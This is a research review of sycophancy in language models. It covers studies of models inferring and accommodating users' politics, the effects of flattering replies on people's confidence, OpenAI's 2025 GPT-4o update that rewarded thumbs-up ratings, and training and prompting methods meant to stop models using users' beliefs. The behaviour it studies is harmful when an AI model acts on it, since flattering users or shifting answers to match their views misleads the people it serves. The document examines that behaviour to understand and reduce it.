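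The researchers separately asked each model to guess the student's politics, and the students rated the guesses. Claude's were at least somewhat accurate for 45 percent of students, and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71 percent. Adding the conversation did not by itself bring the answers significantly closer to the students' views. But when a model could guess a student's politics very accurately, its answers moved closer to the student's views than when it made no guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

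When a user writes "I think it is B", a model can give in by repeating B. A request for a policy on taxes doesn't name a preferred policy, so to match the student's views the model has to infer them from earlier conversation and apply them to a new question. No one asked the model to guess the student's politics before it answered. If the conversation had only made the model more agreeable, its answers should have moved toward the students' views whether or not it could guess them.

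The study still can't show how much the models inferred. Some students may have stated political opinions during the two weeks, perhaps on the same topics. The researchers also could not assign accurate guesses at random, and their regression relates the accuracy of a guess only to the answers given with context. If students whose politics were easy to guess also found the answers without context closer to their views, part of the estimated effect would come from differences between students rather than from a change in the answers.

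Other studies partly fill this gap, though they did not follow real users. According to *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), two models could reliably identify people's political alignment even from discussions that were not explicitly political. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT received remarks by invented people through its memory and custom instructions, and its answers followed the politics those remarks implied.

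*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tested whether accommodation spreads to a topic the user has expressed no view on. Scripted users discussed abortion, then asked about gun control. Of six deployed systems, only Grok extended its accommodation to gun control. All six accommodated users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, so the other five could adapt to a user but did not do so on some political questions. A system can therefore infer a user's politics without changing its answers to match.

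### Personal details and the model's role

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) distinguished a warmer tone from a change of position. They gave nine models the same requests with and without a short description of an invented user's traits, such as age, education and personality. Another model then compared the two replies.

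When users asked for personal advice, the reply to the described user was more emotionally validating in 66 percent of pairs and more hedged or deferential in 70 percent, where 50 percent would mean no difference. But it was more accepting of the user's framing in only 27 percent. Personal details made the models gentler and also more willing to question how users saw their problems. When users had behaved badly, the details again softened the tone but did not change how much responsibility the models assigned to them.

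In debates, personal details made the models more open to the user's opinion in 70 percent of pairs. Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast with advice requests to the model's role, since an adviser uses personal details to diagnose the problem, while a peer uses them to find common ground. This is plausible, but they did not vary the role by itself. The debates also differed from the advice requests in subject and in what the judge measured, and only the debates had users explicitly agree or disagree with something the model had said.

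In a control test with one model, Qwen3 235B, neutral text with no personal relevance did not affect the model's openness in debates, but demographic details alone had a large effect. The user's age is no evidence about biofuels, so in-context updating does not easily explain this result. However, in ten-round debates, a description of the user alone did not make the model switch sides significantly more often. Switching increased significantly only when the user's rebuttals also drew on invented personal experience, which may have made the arguments themselves more persuasive.

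The control seems to conflict with the students' study, in which unrelated conversations increased agreement. Those conversations were as long as the students' own, often tens of thousands of tokens, and that length could matter. The two studies also had different results on whether personal details make models excuse bad behavior. Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models how to use the details, which supports the suspicion that the instruction to personalize caused much of the increase with memory profiles. They found that personal details did not systematically increase sycophancy on factual questions.

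### What agreement does to people

The clearest evidence that sycophancy affects people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2026 *Science* paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people. The models endorsed the user's behavior in 51 percent of cases where a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and in 47 percent of cases involving harmful actions such as forging a signature.

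Three trials with 2,405 participants then tested the effect of such replies. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or critical chatbot for eight turns. The table compares participants who received sycophantic replies with those who received critical ones.

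| Trial | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | +62% | -28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply was labeled as human or AI | +43% | -21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | -10% |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic trial, where participants' belief that they were right rose by about one point on a seven-point scale. Neither a warm tone nor the label changed the effect on these judgments. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the first and third trials, they trusted the sycophantic model 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again.

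The trials had no neutral group because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Some of the gap between endorsement and criticism may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, rather than endorsement making them surer. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right.

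*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues, examined political attitudes in 3,285 people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), brief conversations with chatbots designed to be sycophantic could make attitudes more extreme and more certain, but standard models had no such effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment included the missing comparison with no conversation. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either at once, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

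The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers on objective tasks more accurate. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that it would push people further apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, choices were no closer together or further apart than with no chatbot. Sycophancy pulled people toward their initial leaning, but the useful information in the conversations outweighed or canceled that pull.

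These results are compatible with those in *Science*. An agreeable chatbot can still give people relevant facts they may lack when deciding how to invest. When people describe a quarrel, they already know more about it than the chatbot, which has only their account. People also have more reason to resist being told that they behaved badly than that they misjudged a lottery.

The studies also differ on whether users want sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Their comparison started from an already agreeable model, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism. Users may prefer about as much agreement as current models give them. If so, training on their ratings would make a blunt model more sycophantic, but only up to a point.

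### Confidence without discovery

Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational user. In their model, a user has seen some data d₀ and tells a chatbot the hypothesis they favor, h*. An unbiased chatbot replies with new data d₁ drawn from the world, while a sycophantic one draws d₁ from the data expected if h* were true. The user does not know this and updates by Bayes' rule as if the data came from the world.

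Suppose a user is trying to find the rule behind sequences of three numbers. They think it equally likely that the numbers must rise by two or that they must only be even, and the correct rule is that they must be even. The user proposes "rising by two", and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as an example. If a tenth of the even sequences the user expects to see also rise by two, this example is ten times as likely under the user's rule, so their confidence in it goes from 50 to 91 percent. A second such example raises it to 99 percent. An unbiased chatbot would probably have offered something like 4, 20, 6, which rules out "rising by two".

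Batista and Griffiths also prove that if users propose each hypothesis as often as they believe it, their average belief does not change:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

In the example, half of the users would propose the correct rule, and most of those users would then see a sequence that confirms it. Their growing confidence would offset that of the users who proposed the wrong rule, so individuals would become surer without the group getting any closer to the truth.

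The experiment gave 557 people a similar puzzle, asking them to find the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants proposed a rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
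|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fit the true rule | 29.5% | -56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | -20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default behavior) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. With a fifth version, which was told to praise participants enthusiastically but not told how to choose sequences, 11.8 percent found the rule, so praise was not the reason people failed to find it. The comparison with random sequences is the most convincing, though some of the difference may come from participants who dropped out. In the random-sequence group, 16 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

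The default chatbot clearly used what participants told it, since its examples tended to fit their guesses. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the model may interpret a request for help with a hypothesis as a request to verify it, or may favor examples that continue the conversation coherently. Either could happen even if training didn't reward approval.

The Bayesian user in this model does not suspect the chatbot of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) also simulated users who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic and try to work out how sycophantic it is. They became trapped in false beliefs much less often than unsuspecting users, but more often than when the chatbot made errors unrelated to their views. These simulations describe a possible mechanism for the delusional conversations that Cheng, Sieh and colleagues examined, but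 they can't show that it operated in those cases.

### When users' ratings became a reward

None of these studies involved training a model on the participants' reactions. OpenAI did train on users' reactions for the update it released on April 24 and 25, 2025 to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

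Before the release, most of OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model anyway. In this real case, users' approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. The people who rated the responses had also written the messages, as in the simulations where Williams and colleagues' model learned to target vulnerable users.

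The cause is less certain than accounts of the episode often suggest. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer account, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, including the ratings, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

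Neither account compares versions of the model trained with and without the ratings, reports how much weight the ratings had, or explains why users approved. A user might press thumbs-up because a reply matches their belief, flatters them, or has just convinced them of something. Only the first clearly requires the model to use the user's belief, and only the last involves changing it. A model that praised everyone in the same way could have earned higher ratings without modeling its users.

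### An effect without an incentive

The trials in *Science* show an effect on beliefs, but not an incentive to produce it. Sycophantic replies could have raised people's confidence and, separately, their ratings of the model. There is a control incentive only if people rate the model higher because they have become surer.

Researchers could test whether people's ratings of a reply depend on what they believe after reading it. They could give all participants the same agreeable reply, then tell half of them that the Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong. Lower ratings from that half would suggest that ratings do depend on those beliefs. These participants might also rate the reply lower because they now thought it was inaccurate, but that judgment would itself depend on the changed belief.

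If agreement alone makes people more certain, their beliefs do not meet Farquhar and colleagues' stability condition, and removing the reward for changing those beliefs would not be enough to protect them.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could discourage empty flattery that people come to regret. But people judge their long-term satisfaction after many conversations that may have changed their beliefs. Rewarding it therefore resembles the "final reward" of Carroll and colleagues and could also strengthen the influence route.

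## Attempts to put users' beliefs off limits

If models defer to users because training leaves the users' beliefs unprotected, adding protection should make the models defer less. Researchers have tried adding this protection to the training data, the reward model and the prompt. The four main methods all try to stop a model from using a user's beliefs to choose its answer, and none removes a reward for changing the user's mind.

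A method can reduce sycophancy without confirming this explanation. Deleting a user's opinion from the prompt will stop a model from repeating it, whatever made the model deferential. A more informative test would change what training rewards and keep the prompt the same.

### Opinions that carry no information

The earliest of the four methods uses training data in which the user's opinion doesn't predict the correct answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) built true and false claims from 17 public datasets. One such claim might be that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, or that it does not. In each prompt, an invented linguistics professor agreed or disagreed with the claim, regardless of whether it was true.

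The method works only on claims the model can already judge. If the model can't tell whether a claim is true, training seems to reward agreement and disagreement arbitrarily, and the model may learn to answer at random. Wei and colleagues therefore removed the opinions from 100,000 examples, tested each model on the claims alone, and dropped the ones that model got wrong.

They tested the method on Google's Flan-PaLM models, which tended to accept sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user did. After training, the three larger models rejected such sums almost every time, although the new training data contained no arithmetic. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, accepted all of them. Without the filtering step, one of the larger models behaved erratically.

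The effect was smaller on opinion questions, where models matched the user's view 5 to 10 percent less often. The drop in the smallest model was 8.8 percent, about a third of the increase that instruction tuning had caused.

These results show that a short stage of training can change how much a model relies on a user's opinion. They don't show that earlier training rewarded this reliance, because new training could also override a habit from pretraining. The training data also falsely imply that a linguistics professor's opinion about language is worthless as evidence.

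### The same answer with and without the cue

Wei and colleagues needed to know the correct answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used the model's own answers instead. They paired each plain question with a version in which the user favored a wrong option, as in "I like answer A, but what do you think?" In output training, the model answers the plain question, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the other version. Activation training instead reduces the difference between the model's activations on the two prompts:

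loss = average of ‖h(with cue) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h is the activations of the model being trained, and h₀ is those of the original model. The average covers all layers, but only the text that both prompts end with, because training at every position was unstable.

The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer, in percent. Even a model that ignored users completely would score below 100, since it would sometimes choose the same wrong answer by mistake.

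| Model | Before | After output training | After activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49 | 62 | 64 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70 | 80 | 82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62 | 74 | 73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68 | 80 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 | 89 | 87 |

Accuracy on plain questions changed by less than 3 points in every case. Irpan and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. DPO worked best of all on the smallest model, but it made Gemini more sycophantic, lowering its score from 86 to 73.

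In Gemma 3 4B, output training made the answers to the two prompts more alike but moved the prompts' activations further apart. A model can therefore stop using a user's opinion while still representing it.

The experiment's users favored a wrong answer in both the training pairs and the test, so the models may have partly learned to avoid whatever the user suggests. A test with users who suggest the right answer would show whether they did. The method also depends on the designer to decide which cues are irrelevant. One of the paper's examples is a statement that a math expert usually gives a certain answer, which would be good evidence outside a benchmark.

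### Reward models that ignore a chosen cue

Both of these methods correct a model after it has formed its habits. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, changed the reward itself, which comes closer to testing whether an unprotected reward causes sycophancy. They start from a feature Z that should not affect the reward, such as the length of a reply. A reward model r is invariant to Z if

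r(T(z)) = r(T(z′))

for any two values z and z′, where T(z) is the prompt and reply as they would have been if Z had been z. Designers can rarely produce such pairs, since it is hard to write the same 100-word reply in 50 words. The method therefore imposes a weaker condition, that rewards have the same distribution whatever the value of Z, and penalizes the reward model for any difference. A "conditional" version makes this comparison separately among the replies that raters preferred and those they rejected.

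Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested the penalty on sycophancy by planting a misleading cue in preference pairs. In each prompt, the user tentatively suggested an answer. The preferred reply began "Yes, you are right" in 80 percent of the pairs, and the rejected reply did in the rest. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B by reinforcement learning. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled replies contained the phrase on 93 percent of test prompts. The penalty reduced this to 63 percent, and its conditional version reduced it to 20 percent.

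This is good evidence that protecting a variable in the reward can change what a model learns, even when supervised fine-tuning has already taught it the unwanted habit, but it is weak evidence about users' beliefs. The suggested answer was always correct, so the model never had to choose between the truth and agreeing with the user. The protected variable was also only an opening phrase, which a model could drop while still adopting every wrong suggestion.

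Extending the method to users' beliefs would require choosing Z carefully. Suppose half of the users believe B and half believe C, half of the replies to each group assert B and half assert C, and the reward is 1 when the reply matches the user's belief and 0 otherwise. Half of the replies to each group then earn 1. If Z is the user's belief, the reward distributions for the two groups are identical, so the penalty is zero even though the reward depends only on agreement. The designer would have to define Z as whether the reply matches the user's belief, and label it in every training conversation. If users are usually right, the unconditional penalty would then also discourage true answers.

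Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid specifying in advance what the reward should ignore. Their reward model splits its internal summary of a prompt and reply into two parts. Only one part determines the reward, and training removes from the other anything that would help predict the reward. They report less sycophantic bias as a result. But the part that determines the reward keeps whatever predicts people's choices. If raters prefer replies that match their beliefs, agreement predicts their choices, and nothing in the method is designed to remove it.

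A protected reward model also doesn't address sycophancy learned earlier in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that most sycophancy was in place before preference training, so it recommends starting with the data for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

### Hiding the user's view

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, hid the user's view from the model without changing its training. They used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to clean up after cooking. Each prompt contained both parties' accounts, labeled one as the user's, and asked which side the model would take. Moving the user's label from one account to the other shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds by 9.3 on average, which multiplies the odds by more than 10,000. The shift was 16.1 in Qwen2.5 7B.

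Instructions did little to help. Qwen strongly favored the user whatever the instruction. GPT-4.1 still favored the user when told to answer as if it didn't know who the user was. When told not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user.

In self-blinding, a fresh copy of the model received the same accounts under labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". The original model then received the copy's verdict before giving its own. The copy could not favor the user, because nothing in its prompt identified the user. The original models usually accepted the copy's verdict, which greatly reduced but did not eliminate their bias. GPT-4.1 accepted 83 percent of verdicts for the user and 76 percent of verdicts against the user.

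Christian and Mazor interpret this gap as knowing sycophancy. However, the original model still had the labeled accounts in its context, and the bias they cause could change some decisions without any such knowledge. The success of blinding also isn't evidence about what training rewarded, because blinding removes the information without changing the model's tendencies.

A different kind of instruction may work better. Bhalla and Gligorić had six models consider what the answer would be if the prompt had suggested the opposite, which reduced sycophancy to near zero without making the models less responsive to genuine evidence. Reasoning through a specific alternative may be easier for a model than imagining that it doesn't know something, but the two studies used different tasks.

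### Why deleting an opinion may not hide it

Self-blinding suited these disputes because each prompt contained both accounts, so changing the labels was enough to hide which side was the user's. Real users normally give only their own side, and they often imply a view without stating it. *ELEPHANT* (2025) gives the example "How do I approach my difficult coworker?", which implies that the coworker is at fault but contains no separate statement of opinion to delete.

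Fairness research has long dealt with a similar problem. A lender can delete race from its records and still treat racial groups differently, because addresses, schools and names carry much of the same information. In the university example from causal theory, race was not an input to the predictor, but it still affected the predictions through the applicant's high school. A user's opinion can likewise remain detectable from the wording of a question, earlier conversation or a memory profile. In the two-week study of students, the chatbots moved toward the students' politics even though the questions stated no political opinion.

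Christian and Mazor also tested race and gender, and found that models did not reliably remove clues to these attributes. When told to ignore both, GPT-4.1 sometimes wrote a redacted prompt for a copy of itself. It never stated the person's race or gender in these prompts, but it left gendered pronouns in 33 percent of them. Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78 percent of its redacted prompts.

Adding a properly redacted scenario while leaving the original in the conversation did not work either. The models were told to consider only the redacted version, but GPT-4.1's answers differed from its truly blinded answers by 7.3 on the log-odds scale, compared with 3.9 when it received no special instruction.

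Wang, Zhao and colleagues' own test of discrimination shows how much indirect information can matter. They measured the effect of demographic attributes with regression coefficients, where 0 means no effect. With an ordinary reward model, the average coefficient was 0.018 when prompts stated the attributes and 0.224 when prompts implied them. The better of their two methods roughly halved both figures, to 0.009 and 0.107, but the effect of implied attributes was still about twelve times that of stated ones.

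Checking for leaks requires the information that the designer wants to hide. A lender needs to know applicants' race to find out whether its decisions depend on race. Similarly, a developer would have to infer what users believe to check whether the assistant's answers follow those beliefs.

### Written rules

Developers also write down how their models should treat users. OpenAI's main document is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) says that, under the principle "Seek the truth together", models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays a similar role for Claude. A third-party summary with the same title says it calls for honesty that is non-manipulative and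 free of "epistemic cowardice", and for helpfulness that does not come from a drive to please.

These norms cover more than the four methods do. Epistemic cowardice, such as saying B to avoid disagreement, belongs to the use route, while steering and manipulation belong to the influence route. But the norms do not isolate a variable in the training objective. Developers can train on a norm by having graders mark down replies that violate it, but the reward then depends on what the graders notice, so a reply that misleads both the user and the grader can still score highly.

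Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains why the company prefers broad principles to specific rules. Rules are more predictable and easier to test, but people can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. This argument is reasonable for sycophancy, since no simple rule separates giving in to a user's belief from accepting a sound correction. Relying on principles also means that nobody can tell from the document whether training protects a user's beliefs.

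OpenAI published its principle about seeking the truth two months before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which suggests that developers cannot rely on a norm to offset a reward that favors breaking it.

### What a path-specific objective would need

The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues, which scores an action as if it had not changed a delicate variable, would address the influence route directly. For a single reply y from a language model, the score might be

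score(y) = Σ P(b | default reply) · r(y, b)

The sum is over the beliefs b that the user might hold. P(b | default reply) is the probability that the user would hold b after a default reply, and r(y, b) is the reward for y if the user believes b. The designer therefore has to identify the belief, predict it, and score replies against it.

Opinion heads, the attention heads that Chen and colleagues found in Llama, are one possible place to find the user's belief. Ablating them reduces sycophancy, so they offer some control over how the model uses the belief. But they seem to respond to any answer suggested in the prompt, whoever suggests it. They also act before the model replies, so at most they carry the user's starting belief, whereas the objective requires the belief the user would hold after a default reply.

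Choi and colleagues' decoders are more flexible because they answer questions in ordinary language. Training one on users' opinions would come closest to locating a variable in the model for the user's beliefs, but the existing decoders cover mostly demographic attributes. A decoder also reads only the model's guess about the user, and holding that guess fixed would not prevent the user's actual belief from changing.

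Assumption probes are less suitable because the most relevant one that Cheng, Sieh and colleagues trained estimates whether the user is right, not what the user believes.

The information may also be too spread out to block at any single location. Before their training experiments, Irpan and colleagues replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations on a prompt containing a cue with those from the same prompt without the cue. This raised the share of answers that avoided the user's suggestion from 49 to 86 percent when done at every layer, but only to 65 percent when done at one layer.

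None of these tools forecasts what the user would believe after a default reply. A designer could add the default reply to the conversation and run a decoder again, but this would give the model's estimate of the user's reaction, which someone would have to check against real people's reactions. Randomized trials can measure the average effect of a single reply on beliefs, but not the path-specific effects of a longer conversation.

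Scoring is the most practical part. A reward model reads text, so a designer could rewrite the user's message to express belief b and score the same reply again. The reward model might still favor errors that had convinced its raters, and it could still reward agreement with b. To block the use route as well, the designer could remove the user's view before scoring. This would be self-blinding for the reward model, and indirect clues to the user's view would cause the same problem.

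A simpler method, developed by Papadatos and Freedman in 2024 and described by Irpan and colleagues, lowers the reward when a linear probe detects sycophancy. This discourages deference, but it does not locate or predict a user's belief.

### What protection costs

A model that ignores users' beliefs may also ignore good reasons to change its answer. Shapira and colleagues found this pattern with prompts, steering and pruning. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), Ma, Zou and colleagues also found it after using DPO to train four open models to keep correct answers when a user disagreed without giving evidence. They measured how often the models corrected wrong answers when given a reference note.

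On fact-checking questions, the training made Llama 3.1 8B yield to users 33 points less often but also correct its mistakes 54 points less often. But on questions about obscure subjects, the same model yielded 42 points less often and corrected its mistakes 10 points more often. When Ma and colleagues trained models to yield less and correct more mistakes at the same time, both improved in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3 8B, which had seldom yielded to begin with, yielded more often on all four datasets after training against it.

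In their tests before any training, all four models corrected fewer mistakes when the reference note appeared as the user's own claim. In Qwen3, the average fell from 54 to 40 percent. These models gave too much weight to users' unsupported claims but less weight to evidence when it came from a user, so teaching them to distrust users in general could make them discount that evidence even more.

A better target is to put only the user's bare opinion off limits and still let the model use evidence. *BASIL* does roughly this by training models toward the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from their own estimates, which reduced both sycophancy and errors in updating. This calculation gives the user's opinion no weight, so it would still undervalue the view of someone who knows the subject.

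Personalization raises a similar difficulty, since the personal details in Kelley and Riedl's advice experiment made models more willing to question how users framed their problems. One compromise would be to have a copy of the model that can't see the user's view decide the answer, and a model that can see it explain that answer. This would work well for the question about B, which has the same answer for everyone. It would work less well for a question about whether to accept a job, because good advice depends on what the user wants, and people often reveal what they want in the same sentences as what they believe.
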